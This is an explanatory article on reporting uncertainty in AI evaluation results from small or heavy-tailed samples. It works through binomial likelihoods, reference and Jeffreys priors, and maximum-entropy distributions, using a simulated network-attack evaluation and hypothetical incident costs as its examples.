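# Reporting uncertainty in AI evaluation results with small or heavy-tailed samples

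## What an evaluation result can say about an AI system

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. An evaluator gives the system one or more tasks, scores each attempt and publishes a summary, usually a percentage or an average. Developers, regulators and customers use that summary to decide whether to release, restrict or buy a model. These decisions depend on how the system will behave in future, but the summary describes a limited number of past attempts. Statistical inference provides methods for estimating future behaviour from those attempts and for stating how wrong the estimate might be.

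With thousands of attempts, most of these methods give nearly the same answer. Evaluations of difficult skills rarely have that many, because hard tasks are expensive to write and slow to run. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a test of 15 competition mathematics problems, another of 75 machine-learning competitions, and a set of 510 labelled legal documents that cost around $2 million.

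### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. The model under test repeatedly writes out some reasoning, issues a command and reads the output. It has security-testing tools and up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a summary replaces the earlier part of a long transcript, and that the model learns whether it has finished the attack but gets no feedback on partial progress.

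In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across the ten. No earlier model had completed all 32. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) completed them in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

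These models are no longer the strongest. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models that solved a harder network in every completed run. But the April result is typical of the data evaluators have, and it is small enough to work through by hand.

### The estimand and the sample

Three successes in ten attempts is an observed success rate of 30%. To judge how accurate that figure is, an evaluator first has to define the estimand, which is the quantity they want to measure. A natural choice here is the April checkpoint's success rate over an endless series of attempts at The Last Ones, with the same tools and the same budget of 100 million tokens. This rate, written θ (theta), is a number between 0 and 1.

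θ depends on each condition in that description. Performance was still rising when the token budget ran out, so θ would probably be higher with a larger budget. Combining the April and May results to get 9 of 20 would not estimate either checkpoint's success rate. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so θ is not the success rate against a company that defends itself.

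A broader estimand is the success rate across all similar networks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws this distinction for tests made of questions. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. AISI's ten attempts all took place on one network, so they give much less information about the broader estimand than attempts on ten different networks would. They show how results vary between attempts, but not between networks. AISI had one other network at the time, Cooling Tower, and the April checkpoint could not complete it.

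A mistake in the set-up can also change the estimand. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's researchers as saying that a misconfiguration in the harder test gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than planned. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are therefore evidence about an attacker who starts with that extra access, and more runs with the same error would not have changed this.

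The sample is the set of attempts the evaluator observes. The usual formulas assume that these attempts are independent, meaning that for a given θ the outcome of one does not change the probability of success in any other. This is plausible for ten runs if each starts from a fresh copy of the network and the model keeps no memory between them, but not for the 32 steps within a run. Those steps form a chain, so a run that gets stuck early misses most of what comes later. If ten runs average 22 steps each, they complete about 220 steps out of 320, but an evaluator who treated these as 320 separate trials would claim far too much precision. Bowyer and colleagues identify the same problem in reading-comprehension tests that ask several questions about one passage.

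### Likelihood, prior and posterior

If the ten attempts are independent and share one success rate θ, the number of successes *k* in *n* attempts follows the binomial distribution:

P(k | θ) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The vertical bar means "given". For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the formula becomes 120 × θ³ × (1 − θ)⁷, where 120 is the number of ways to place three successes among ten attempts. The formula is called the likelihood when the data are held at 3 of 10 and θ varies. It peaks at 0.267 when θ = 0.3, and equals 0.117 at θ = 0.5, 0.057 at θ = 0.1 and 0.009 at θ = 0.7. A success rate of 70% is therefore hard to believe, because it would produce this result in only about one of every 111 sets of ten attempts. A rate of 50% is still quite possible, because it would produce this result in about one of every nine.

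The likelihood is not yet a probability distribution for θ. (The area under the curve is 1/11, where a probability distribution needs an area of 1.) To get probabilities for θ itself, one needs a prior, the probability distribution for θ before the data are taken into account. Bayes' theorem combines the prior p(θ) with the likelihood:

p(θ | k) = P(k | θ) p(θ) / ∫ P(k | t) p(t) dt

The integral runs over every possible rate *t* from 0 to 1 and only scales the total probability to 1. The result, p(θ | k), is the posterior distribution of θ given the data.

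Suppose, for example, that θ can only be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6, and that the prior gives each a probability of one third. The likelihoods are 0.057, 0.267 and 0.042, which add up to 0.367. Dividing each by that total gives posterior probabilities of 16%, 73% and 12%. With a prior of 80% on 0.1 and 10% on each of the others, the same data give 60%, 35% and 6%, so 0.1 is now more probable than 0.3.

In practice, θ can take any value between 0 and 1. The simplest prior is uniform, which spreads probability evenly over that range. With this prior, a result of 3 out of 10 gives a posterior mean of one third.

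### Intervals and predictions

A credible interval is a range that contains the unknown quantity with a stated posterior probability. With the uniform prior, a 95% credible interval for the April checkpoint's success rate is wide, from about 0.11 to 0.61.

A confidence interval, by contrast, needs no prior. It comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, such as 95%. Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly mistake this percentage for the probability that θ lies in the one interval an evaluator has computed.

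An interval's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value, and it can be lower than the stated level. The textbook 95% interval for a proportion is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share of successes and n is the number of attempts. If the true rate is 0.3 and an evaluator makes ten attempts, this interval contains 0.3 only when there are between 2 and 6 successes. That happens 84% of the time, so the interval's coverage is 84% rather than 95%. Coverage improves slowly with more data. In simulations with 100 attempts and true rates spread over the whole range, Bowyer and colleagues found coverage of 92.5%. Coverage is also a useful test of Bayesian credible intervals, since an evaluator can check how often a 95% credible interval would contain the true value.

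When the question is about future attempts rather than θ, the predictive distribution gives their probabilities, averaged over the posterior to account for uncertainty about θ. With the uniform prior, the predictive probability that the next attempt succeeds is one third. For ten further attempts by the same checkpoint, the probability of six or more successes is 14%. Setting θ to exactly the observed 30% would give 5%.

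An unchanged model could plausibly have produced the May increase from three successes to six by chance. AISI had better grounds than this increase for calling the newer checkpoint stronger, because it also solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

Confidence intervals and predictions are easy to confuse, even for specialists. A confidence interval gives a range for the underlying rate. A range for the score on a repeat evaluation has to be wider, because the repeat has sampling error of its own. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written for an international network of government AI institutes, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, but it describes one as the range of scores to expect if the evaluation were repeated with similar questions, which is closer to a prediction.

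### When one value outweighs the rest

In pass/fail results, no single attempt can count for more than one, but costs and harms have no such limit. Suppose a company logs ten incidents involving an AI system, with costs in thousands of pounds of 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11, 18 and 240. The first nine add up to £60,000, a quarter of the tenth. Nine of the ten incidents cost less than the average of £30,000.

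Most of that average comes from one incident. If the company had closed its log before that incident, the average would have been 6.7, and if the incident had cost twice as much, it would have been 54. The textbook 95% interval for the mean runs from about −16 to 76, which includes negative costs.

Data like these suggest that the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than in an exponential distribution. In an exponential distribution, each fixed increase in cost cuts the chance of exceeding it by the same factor. If one incident in 10 costs more than 20, then one in 100 costs more than 40 and one in 10,000 costs more than 80. In a typical heavy tail, each doubling of the cost cuts the chance by the same factor. If that factor is three, one incident in 30 costs more than 40 and one in 90 costs more than 80, so very large costs are rare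 but not negligible.

An exponential distribution fits the invented log badly. If ten costs are drawn independently from the same exponential distribution, whatever its mean, the chance that one exceeds the sum of the other nine is 10/2⁹, or about 2%. The chance that one is at least four times that sum, as in the log, is 10/5⁹, or about one in 195,000.

When a distribution has a heavy tail, much of its true mean can come from rare events that a sample of ten usually misses. Most such samples therefore give an average that is too low, while the few that include an extreme value give one that is far too high. For the heaviest tails, the true mean is infinite, so the sample average doesn't converge to a finite value however large the sample. Ten incidents are enough to suggest that a tail is heavy, but any estimate of how heavy is very uncertain.

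### The reporting problem

A posterior depends on a prior, and readers of an evaluation have different priors. These differences hardly matter when there is plenty of data, but they noticeably affect the posterior when there are only ten attempts.

To see by how much, we can compare three readers whose priors are beta distributions. A beta distribution has two positive parameters, *a* and *b*, a density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, and a mean of a/(a + b). Updating it adds the number of successes to *a* and the number of failures to *b*. The uniform prior has *a* = *b* = 1. The table compares AISI's 3 of 10 with a hypothetical 30 of 100.

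| Prior | Prior mean | Posterior mean after 3 of 10 | Posterior mean after 30 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9), a sceptic about the model's ability | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Beta(8, 2), a reader who expects success | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

After ten attempts, the sceptic expects one success in five and the third reader expects more than one in two. An evaluator who publishes a single posterior has to use some prior. If it is the evaluator's own, the result includes the evaluator's opinion but is presented as a measurement. The problem is worse for the incident costs, because the prior must also cover costs above 240, where the company has no observations and where most of the expected harm may lie.

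Publishing the raw counts lets readers with different priors do their own calculations. Evaluators should publish them in any case, but often do not. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources of benchmark results and found that 34 did not disclose the number of independent attempts per task. Even with the counts, many readers have no worked-out prior and want a usable figure, so the evaluator still needs a defensible way to calculate one.

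There are two ways to choose a distribution by a stated rule instead of personal judgement. One is to use a reference prior, which maximises the information the data are expected to add under a given statistical model. It is meant to let the data dominate the posterior as far as the model allows, so that evaluators who agree on the model and the quantity of interest get the same prior, whatever their own opinions.

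A maximum-entropy distribution is the most spread-out distribution that satisfies stated constraints, such as a known average or an upper limit on cost. Spread is judged relative to a chosen base measure, which is the weighting that defines what counts as evenly spread. The distribution is meant to build in only the stated constraints, so a reader who rejects the result can look for the fault in a short list of published assumptions.

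## Deriving a reference prior for the evaluation

An evaluator can derive a reference prior before running any tests. For pass/fail results, the derivation takes a few lines and gives a beta distribution. Most disputes are about what the prior depends on, such as the rule for stopping the test or the number of categories in a rubric.

### Missing information

In 1979 the statistician José Bernardo proposed choosing the prior that leaves the most for the data to add. He measured what a dataset *x* adds by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior π(θ) to the posterior π(θ | x):

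∫ π(θ | x) log [π(θ | x) / π(θ)] dθ

The divergence is zero if the data leave the distribution unchanged, and it grows as the posterior becomes sharper or moves away from the prior. Its average over all possible datasets, weighted by their predictive probability, is the information an evaluator should expect from the experiment.

An evaluator who is certain that θ = 0.3 expects to gain zero bits of information from a single pass/fail attempt, because neither outcome could change their mind. With a uniform prior, the expected gain is 0.28 bits. The maximum is one bit, which requires a prior with half its probability on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1, so that one attempt reveals θ. That prior is unsuitable in practice because it rules out every rate in between.

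More attempts don't remove the problem, because maximising the expected information from any finite number of observations gives a prior concentrated on a finite set of values, as Kass and Wasserman note in their 1996 review, *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*. Bernardo therefore imagined repeating the experiment without limit. Endless repeats would reveal θ exactly, so the information expected from them measures how much information the evaluator lacks at the start. He called this the missing information, and the reference prior maximises it.

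Learning a continuous quantity exactly takes infinitely many bits, so Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors*, compare priors by the difference in expected information. They restrict two priors to the same bounded range, compute the expected information from *k* repeats under each, and take the limit of the difference as *k* grows. A reference prior must do at least as well as any competitor in that limit. For pass/fail data, expected information grows without bound under both the reference prior and the uniform prior, but the reference prior's advantage approaches about 0.21 bits.

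### The explicit formula

The definition does not tell an evaluator how to find the prior. For a model with one continuous unknown, Berger and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the following formula does:

π(θ) = lim f_k(θ) / f_k(θ₀), as k → ∞

f_k(θ) = exp { ∫ p(x⁽ᵏ⁾ | θ) log π\*(θ | x⁽ᵏ⁾) dx⁽ᵏ⁾ }

Here *x* is the whole dataset from one evaluation, such as ten outcomes, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the data from *k* imaginary, independent repeats of that evaluation. The term p(x⁽ᵏ⁾ | θ) is the probability of those data if θ is the true rate. The working prior π\* can be almost any positive function, and π\*(θ | x⁽ᵏ⁾) is the height of the resulting posterior at θ. The integral (a sum for counts) averages the logarithm of that height over all the data that θ could produce, and the exponential undoes the logarithm. The value θ₀ is any fixed point inside the range of θ, and dividing by f_k(θ₀) removes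 the growth that all values of θ share.

The formula therefore gives more weight to rates that repeated evaluations would estimate more precisely. The working prior has little effect because the imaginary data eventually outweigh it. When the integral can't be solved analytically, an evaluator can approximate it by simulating datasets with a moderate *k*.

For *N* imaginary pass/fail attempts, the posterior is close to a normal curve with variance θ(1 − θ)/*N*. The average log height of this curve at the true rate is then close to ½ log [*N* / (2πe θ(1 − θ))], where π ≈ 3.14159. Taking the exponential and dividing by the value at θ₀ cancels *N* and leaves a function proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)).

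### The pass/fail prior

We can derive the same prior more quickly because, in regular models with one parameter, the reference prior equals the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. Fisher information measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves on average, and so how well the data separate neighbouring values of θ.

For one attempt, let *x* be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The log-likelihood is

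x log θ + (1 − x) log(1 − θ)

and its second derivative with respect to θ is

−x/θ² − (1 − x)/(1 − θ)²

The average of *x* is θ. Putting θ in place of *x* and reversing the sign gives the Fisher information:

I(θ) = 1/θ + 1/(1 − θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ))

With *n* attempts the information is *n* times as large, but a constant factor doesn't change the prior. The square root of the information is proportional to θ^(−½)(1 − θ)^(−½), which is the shape of a Beta(½, ½) distribution.

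This prior rises steeply towards both ends, with 20% of its probability below θ = 0.1 and another 20% above 0.9. A uniform prior puts 10% in each of those ranges. *Learning Approximately Objective Priors* (Nalisnick and Smyth, 2017) uses it as an example of why flat and objective are different properties.

Updating works as before. AISI's 3 successes in 10 attempts give a Beta(3.5, 7.5) posterior with a mean of 0.318, compared with 0.333 under the uniform prior. For 5 successes in 30, the two means are 0.177 and 0.188. Berger, Bernardo and Sun, in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, call that difference negligible in practice because the posterior standard error is about 0.07.

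### Changing the scale

The uniform prior is simpler and gives similar answers to the other prior, but its flatness depends on the scale. Many analysts work with log-odds, φ = log(θ/(1 − θ)), instead of θ. Someone who knows nothing about θ presumably knows nothing about φ either, so a flat prior on φ looks just as reasonable. Converting a density from φ to θ means multiplying it by dφ/dθ = 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so the flat prior on log-odds becomes θ⁻¹(1 − θ)⁻¹, which puts much more weight near 0 and 1. After 3 successes in 10, its posterior mean is 0.300, compared with 0.333 under the uniform prior.

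The reference prior avoids this conflict. On the log-odds scale, the Fisher information is I(θ) × (dθ/dφ)², which works out as θ(1 − θ). Its square root is the prior for φ. Multiplying by dφ/dθ to return to the original scale gives

√(θ(1 − θ)) × 1/(θ(1 − θ)) = 1/√(θ(1 − θ))

and this is the Beta(½, ½) shape again. Berger and colleagues show that the same holds for any one-to-one change of scale, because relabelling the unknown quantity does not alter how much information the data are expected to add. Two evaluators who agree on the model will therefore reach the same conclusions about θ whichever scale they use.

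### Two labs with the same counts

Agreeing on the model includes agreeing on when to stop the test. Suppose lab A plans ten attempts and sees three successes. Lab B plans to stop at its third success, which comes on the tenth attempt, so both labs report 3 of 10.

For lab B the number of attempts is random. If the lab waits for *r* successes, it needs r/θ attempts on average, and the probability of needing exactly *n* is

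(n − 1)! / ((r − 1)! (n − r)!) × θʳ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ

Averaging the second derivative over the number of attempts *n*, instead of holding *n* fixed, gives a Fisher information of r/(θ²(1 − θ)). The reference prior becomes θ⁻¹(1 − θ)^(−½). It gives more weight to low rates because a low rate makes the test run longer, which yields more information.

| | Lab A, ten planned attempts | Lab B, run to the third success |
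|---|---|---|
| Reference prior | θ^(−½)(1 − θ)^(−½) | θ⁻¹(1 − θ)^(−½) |
| Posterior | Beta(3.5, 7.5) | Beta(3, 7.5) |
| Posterior mean | 0.318 | 0.286 |
| Probability that θ exceeds 0.5 | 10% | 7% |

Many statisticians regard this as a serious fault because the reference prior violates the likelihood principle, which requires the same inferences from experiments with proportional likelihoods. Lab A's likelihood is 120 θ³(1 − θ)⁷ and lab B's is 36 θ³(1 − θ)⁷, so they differ only by a constant. Kass and Wasserman add that the posterior can depend on the order in which batches arrive. Suppose that lab A, after its ten attempts, continues until the next success and needs five more attempts. If it derives its prior from the first batch and updates twice, the posterior mean is 0.281. If the same two batches arrive in the opposite order, the posterior mean is 0.258.

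One reply is that Berger and colleagues design a reference prior to work well over repeated use with a specified model, not to describe anyone's beliefs about θ. How a procedure behaves over repeated use depends on when the testing stops. A weaker reply, which Kass and Wasserman mention without much enthusiasm, is that the choice of design is itself informative. This doesn't fit the example well, because a lab that commits to waiting for three successes presumably expects them to arrive, yet its prior moves towards lower rates.

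This won't satisfy someone who accepts the likelihood principle without exceptions. In practice, the labs' posteriors differ by little compared with the uncertainty in either one. An evaluator can reduce the problem by publishing the stopping rule with the counts, and by choosing one prior at the start and keeping it as batches arrive, so that the order of the batches has no effect. A lab with no stopping rule, which runs the model until the results look convincing, is a harder case because it has no settled sampling model from which to derive a reference prior.

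### Checking that the posterior is finite

Lab B's prior is improper because its mass near θ = 0 is infinite. Lab B can use it safely, since the lab stops only after three successes and each success multiplies the posterior by θ. But if lab A used the same prior and saw no successes in ten attempts, the result would be proportional to θ⁻¹(1 − θ)^9.5, which still has infinite mass and so is not a probability distribution.

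If the lab tries to fix this by excluding very small rates, the posterior mean depends heavily on the cut-off. The mean is 2.3% if the lab excludes rates below one in a thousand but 0.9% if it excludes only rates below one in a million, and no data support either cut-off.

This is why Berger and colleagues require a reference prior to be permissible as well as to maximise the missing information. A permissible prior must give a posterior with finite mass for every dataset the model could produce. That posterior must also be close, on average over those datasets, to the posteriors from finite priors on ever larger bounded ranges.

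The second condition matters because a finite posterior can still mislead badly. In an example by Fraser, Monette and Ng that Berger and colleagues discuss, θ is a positive whole number and the observation *x* is either θ/2 rounded down, 2θ or 2θ + 1, each with probability one third. After seeing *x*, a flat prior gives the values 2x and 2x + 1 a combined probability of two thirds. But θ is one of those values only when *x* was θ/2 rounded down, which happens a third of the time. A prior proportional to 1/θ is permissible here and corrects the mismatch.

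Beta(½, ½) has finite mass, so it gives a finite posterior for any pass/fail result. For slightly richer models, we need to check that the posterior is finite. Suppose that a tool fails silently in half of all runs, so that each score is equally likely to come from a normal curve centred on 0 or from one centred on θ. However large θ is, every score might have come from a failed run. The likelihood therefore stays above some positive number for all θ, and a flat prior over an unlimited range gives a posterior with infinite mass. The Jeffreys prior does too, although Berger and colleagues say that this is very rare with a single parameter.

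A more common case is a model in which average scores vary from task to task and the evaluator estimates the variance between tasks, τ². The familiar prior 1/τ² gives a posterior with infinite total mass, because the data can never rule out a variance of zero. Many analysts replace it with a very spread-out prior of finite mass. In Berger and colleagues' example, almost all of the resulting posterior is near zero whatever the data are. The software finishes normally, so the analyst may not notice the problem. Berger and colleagues recommend a prior on the variance proportional to 1/τ, which is the same as a flat prior on τ.

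### Several quantities of interest

Most statistical models more complex than simple pass/fail have several unknowns (the tail models needed for incident costs have at least two). Maximising the missing information about all of them at once often leads to the Jeffreys prior for several parameters, which can give poor results. Kass and Wasserman describe a case that Jeffreys himself found unacceptable. Suppose an evaluator uses this prior to estimate the average scores of ten AI models from 30 results with a common spread. For a given average and estimated spread, the uncertainty about any one AI model's average is no greater than if all 30 results were used to estimate a single average.

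Bernardo's solution works in stages. The evaluator names the quantity of interest and treats the others as nuisance parameters, which are needed in the model but not reported. The evaluator then finds a reference prior for the nuisance parameters with the quantity of interest held fixed, and uses it to average them out of the model. The resulting model has one unknown, so the earlier method applies. If the nuisance prior is improper, these steps must be done on bounded ranges and then taken to a limit. If there are several nuisance parameters, the evaluator also ranks them. Consonni, Fouskakis and colleagues (2018), in *Prior Distributions for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, stress that the evaluator must declare this ranking in advance, because a different ranking can give a different prior.

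For example, suppose score improvements follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the report is about μ or σ, the reference prior is 1/σ. If it is about the standardised improvement μ/σ, the prior is 1/(σ√(2σ² + μ²)). Two teams could therefore analyse the same scores with different priors because only one of them reports the standardised improvement.

Using one prior for everything can give wrong answers, although it would be simpler. *Overall Objective Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2015) gives an example. Suppose an evaluator measures many tasks once each, with normal error of variance 1, and uses a flat prior for every task's true score. The posterior for each task is sensible, but the posterior for the average squared true score concentrates around a value 2 units too high, because the measurement error adds one unit and the flat prior adds another.

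They still wanted an overall prior for cases where several quantities matter, and studied three ways to find one. Sometimes the reference prior is the same whichever quantity is of interest, so an analyst can use that prior. Otherwise, the analyst can search a family of priors for the one whose posteriors are closest, on average, to the separate reference posteriors. The third option is to treat the family's own parameter as unknown and derive a reference prior for it.

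Berger and colleagues' main example applies directly to rubrics, where a grader puts each response into one of *m* categories. The Jeffreys prior acts like half an extra response in every category. With 1,000 categories and three responses, two in one category and one in another, it adds 500 imaginary responses to the three real ones. The two observed categories together get a posterior probability of only 4/503, or 0.8%. Berger and colleagues recommend adding roughly 1/*m* to each category instead, or about one imaginary response in total. The observed categories then get about 50% and 25%.

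The statistician Frank Tuyl argued that this prior is inadequate when some categories have zero counts, and defended the uniform prior, which adds 1 to each category. Suppose a rubric has five categories, one of them "dangerous advice", and none of ten responses falls in that category. Adding 1/5 to each category gives a 44% posterior probability that the true rate of dangerous advice is below one in a thousand, which ten responses can hardly support. The uniform prior gives 1.4%. Treating the category as a separate pass/fail question, with a Beta(½, ½) prior, gives 11%.

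The uniform prior does even worse than the Jeffreys prior in the table of 1,000 categories, so neither works for every rubric. If the evaluation is about one harmful category, ranking the parameters by interest already leads to the pass/fail analysis, and the evaluator doesn't need an overall prior. If the whole profile matters, the number of categories strongly affects the answer and belongs in the report. Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña (2015), in *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, object more broadly that the methods based on a family of priors offer no general guidance on choosing the family, which brings back some of the arbitrariness that reference priors are supposed to remove.

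### Defaults in small samples

A reference prior is derived by assuming endless repeats of the experiment, but evaluators apply it to ten attempts. Kass and Wasserman conclude that when samples are small relative to the number of parameters, "it is dangerous to put faith in any 'default' solution". They would use default priors mainly for large samples, where the data dominate and the choice of rule makes little difference. Estimating one rate from ten attempts is a less extreme case than estimating the probabilities of 1,000 categories from three responses. But Kass and Wasserman give no threshold for when the data dominate, and they call determining this the biggest open issue.

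Defenders of reference priors mostly accept that no prior represents pure ignorance. Harold Jeffreys came to think that statisticians could settle on priors by international agreement, as they do with units of measurement. Berger and colleagues call objective priors a professional convention, justified by how well the resulting procedures perform. They also expect these procedures to give sensible answers in samples too small for large-sample theory. Nalisnick and Smyth treat a reference prior as a baseline against which to test subjective priors, and Consonni and colleagues see objective and subjective analyses as complementary.

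A reference prior is easier to defend as a convention than as a way to let the data alone determine the result. Kass and Wasserman consider comparing two default priors as a check, but warn that the comparison may reveal more about the priors than about the data. The example of 3 successes in 10 supports this warning. The four default priors in this section give posterior means between 0.29 and 0.33, so the estimate looks stable, but the sceptic's and optimist's priors described earlier give 0.20 and 0.55.

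## Building a maximum-entropy distribution from stated constraints

A reference prior needs only a statistical model from the evaluator. Evaluators often know a little more, such as how often earlier models succeeded on similar networks, or the average cost of incidents in an insurer's records. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed turning such facts into a probability distribution by choosing the distribution with the highest entropy, or spread, among all those that fit the facts.

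The constraints must be testable. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) calls information testable if there is a procedure for deciding whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. For example, "there is a 90% probability that the success rate is below 0.2" is testable, but "the result surprised the red team" is not, although it may well be relevant.

### The general solution

For a distribution p(x) and a base measure m(x), the entropy is

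H = −∫ p(x) log [p(x)/m(x)] dx

It is highest when *p* has the same shape as *m*. Each constraint fixes the average of some function of *x*:

∫ p(x) fₖ(x) dx = Fₖ

The total probability must also be 1. To maximise H under these conditions, we attach a Lagrange multiplier to each one and look for the point where small changes in *p* no longer matter:

J = H − (λ₀ − 1)(∫ p dx − 1) − Σ λₖ(∫ p fₖ dx − Fₖ)

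Differentiating with respect to the value of *p* at a single point *x* and setting the result to zero gives

−log [p(x)/m(x)] − λ₀ − Σ λₖ fₖ(x) = 0

and therefore

p(x) = m(x) exp(−Σ λₖ fₖ(x)) / Z

where Z = exp(λ₀) is the number that makes the total probability 1. The constraints determine the multipliers through Fₖ = −∂ log Z/∂λₖ. If *q* is any other distribution that satisfies the same constraints, its entropy is lower than that of *p* by exactly ∫ q log(q/p) dx, which is never negative, so *p* is the maximum.

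Jaynes points out that a constraint the others already imply gets a multiplier of zero and drops out. He also notes that if the constraints contradict each other, the equations have no solution, so the evaluator can detect the contradiction.

### Priors and data models

The variable *x* can stand for an unknown parameter, such as a success rate θ, and the resulting distribution is then a prior. It can also stand for the data, such as the cost of one incident. The distribution is then a model of how the data arise, and the evaluator may still need a prior for its parameters. Because the formula is the same for both uses, it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

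Jaynes derives the binomial distribution this way, starting from all 2ⁿ possible sequences of *n* passes and fails and fixing only the expected number of successes, at nθ. The maximum-entropy distribution gives each sequence with *k* successes the probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. The attempts are independent because no constraint describes how one affects another. For the 32 chained steps within a single simulated attack, the evaluator knows something about how one step affects another and has to state it. If the constraints also fix how often each pair of outcomes occurs in succession, the result for long sequences is a Markov chain, in which each outcome depends on the one before.

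### One fact about a success rate

With a uniform base measure and no constraints, the prior for θ is uniform. Now suppose the evaluator requires a prior mean of 0.1, perhaps because earlier models succeeded in about a tenth of their attempts. The prior becomes proportional to exp(−λθ) between 0 and 1, with a mean of

1/λ − 1/(e^λ − 1)

Setting this to 0.1 gives λ = 9.995. After AISI's 3 successes in 10 attempts, the posterior is proportional to θ³(1 − θ)⁷ exp(−λθ), and it peaks where

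3/θ − 7/(1 − θ) = λ

Without the constraint, λ is zero and the posterior peaks at 0.30, with a mean of 0.33. Adding the constraint moves the peak to 0.16 and the mean to 0.205. The sceptic's Beta(1, 9) prior, which also has a mean of 0.1, gave a posterior mean of 0.20. The maximum-entropy rule is intended to keep opinion out of the prior, but constraining the prior mean to 0.1 was enough to produce nearly the same answer as the sceptic's.

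The stated mean has this much effect because constraining only the mean leaves the prior highest at θ = 0. Even a prior mean of 0.3, which matches the observed rate, moves the posterior peak down to 0.25. An evaluator who considers 0.3 a central guess has to add another constraint, such as one on the variance.

The prior also depends on how the evaluator words the fact. If the fact is "90% probability below 0.2", the prior density is 4.5 everywhere below 0.2 and 0.125 everywhere above it. The posterior then peaks at exactly 0.2, which reflects the evaluator's choice of threshold and nothing about the AI model.

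### How the constraint determines the tail

The choice of constraint matters more when modeling harm severities, because they have no upper limit. Suppose severities are at least 1, in some unit, and average 10. If the evaluator fixes the mean, f(x) = x and the density falls exponentially from 1 upwards. If the evaluator fixes the mean of log x instead, the density is proportional to exp(−λ log x) = x^(−λ), a power law called the Pareto distribution. Its tail exponent α is 1 divided by the mean of log x. If the mean of log x is 0.9, then α ≈ 1.11 and the distribution's mean is α/(α − 1) = 10, the same as the exponential's.

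| | Mean fixed at 10 | Mean logarithm fixed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Shifted exponential | Pareto |
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Median | 7.2 | 1.9 |
| 99.9% quantile | 63 | 501 |
| Chance of a cost above 100 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 167 |
| Share of total cost from the worst 0.1% of incidents | 0.7% | 50% |

Both columns are maximum-entropy distributions with a mean of 10, but they differ greatly for the worst incidents. An evaluator who imposed both constraints would get the Pareto, because its mean is already 10 and so the mean constraint's multiplier is zero.

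Jaynes says that the maximum-entropy principle gives reliable predictions only for quantities whose distribution comes out sharply peaked. It works so well in statistical mechanics because the enormous number of possible microscopic states typically makes relative widths about 10⁻¹². The exponential in the table is far wider, with a standard deviation of 9 around a mean of 10, so assuming only a mean does not make it the cautious choice.

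### Constraints on the worst losses

Many financial firms operate under limits on their worst losses and know much less about the rest of the distribution of returns. *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy* (Geman, Geman and Taleb, 2014) starts from two such limits on a portfolio's return. The value at risk is the loss that the portfolio exceeds with a stated small probability, and the expected shortfall is the average loss when it does.

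These two constraints alone have no maximum-entropy solution. They don't constrain how returns are distributed on the safe side of the threshold, so the remaining probability can spread over an ever wider range and the entropy rises without limit. Adding a constraint on the overall mean return gives a solution made of two exponential curves that meet at the threshold, one extending into the losses and the other into the gains. If the third constraint instead fixes an average logarithm on the safe side, the gains follow a power law. The losses beyond the threshold stay exponential because the shortfall constraint still fixes their mean.

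Geman and colleagues contrast this with assuming a normal distribution, which has only two parameters, so the two loss limits determine it completely. Suppose a portfolio has a 5% chance of losing more than 10, with an average loss of 15 when it does. Under a normal distribution, its average gain must be 9.7 and its standard deviation 12.0. It is unreasonable to derive the expected profit from two statements about bad outcomes. The maximum-entropy version lets the analyst set the mean separately.

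The method suits portfolios because a firm can enforce its loss limits by buying insurance or selling at a preset price. Nobody can enforce an average cost for severe AI incidents, so an evaluator who uses the method has no such mechanism to justify the exponential tail it produces. Suppose 5% of incidents cost more than 100, and those incidents cost 200 on average. With an exponential tail beyond 100, one incident in 162,000 costs more than 1,000. With a Pareto tail beyond 100 that has the same probability and average, one in 2,000 does.

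### A method for small language-model evaluations

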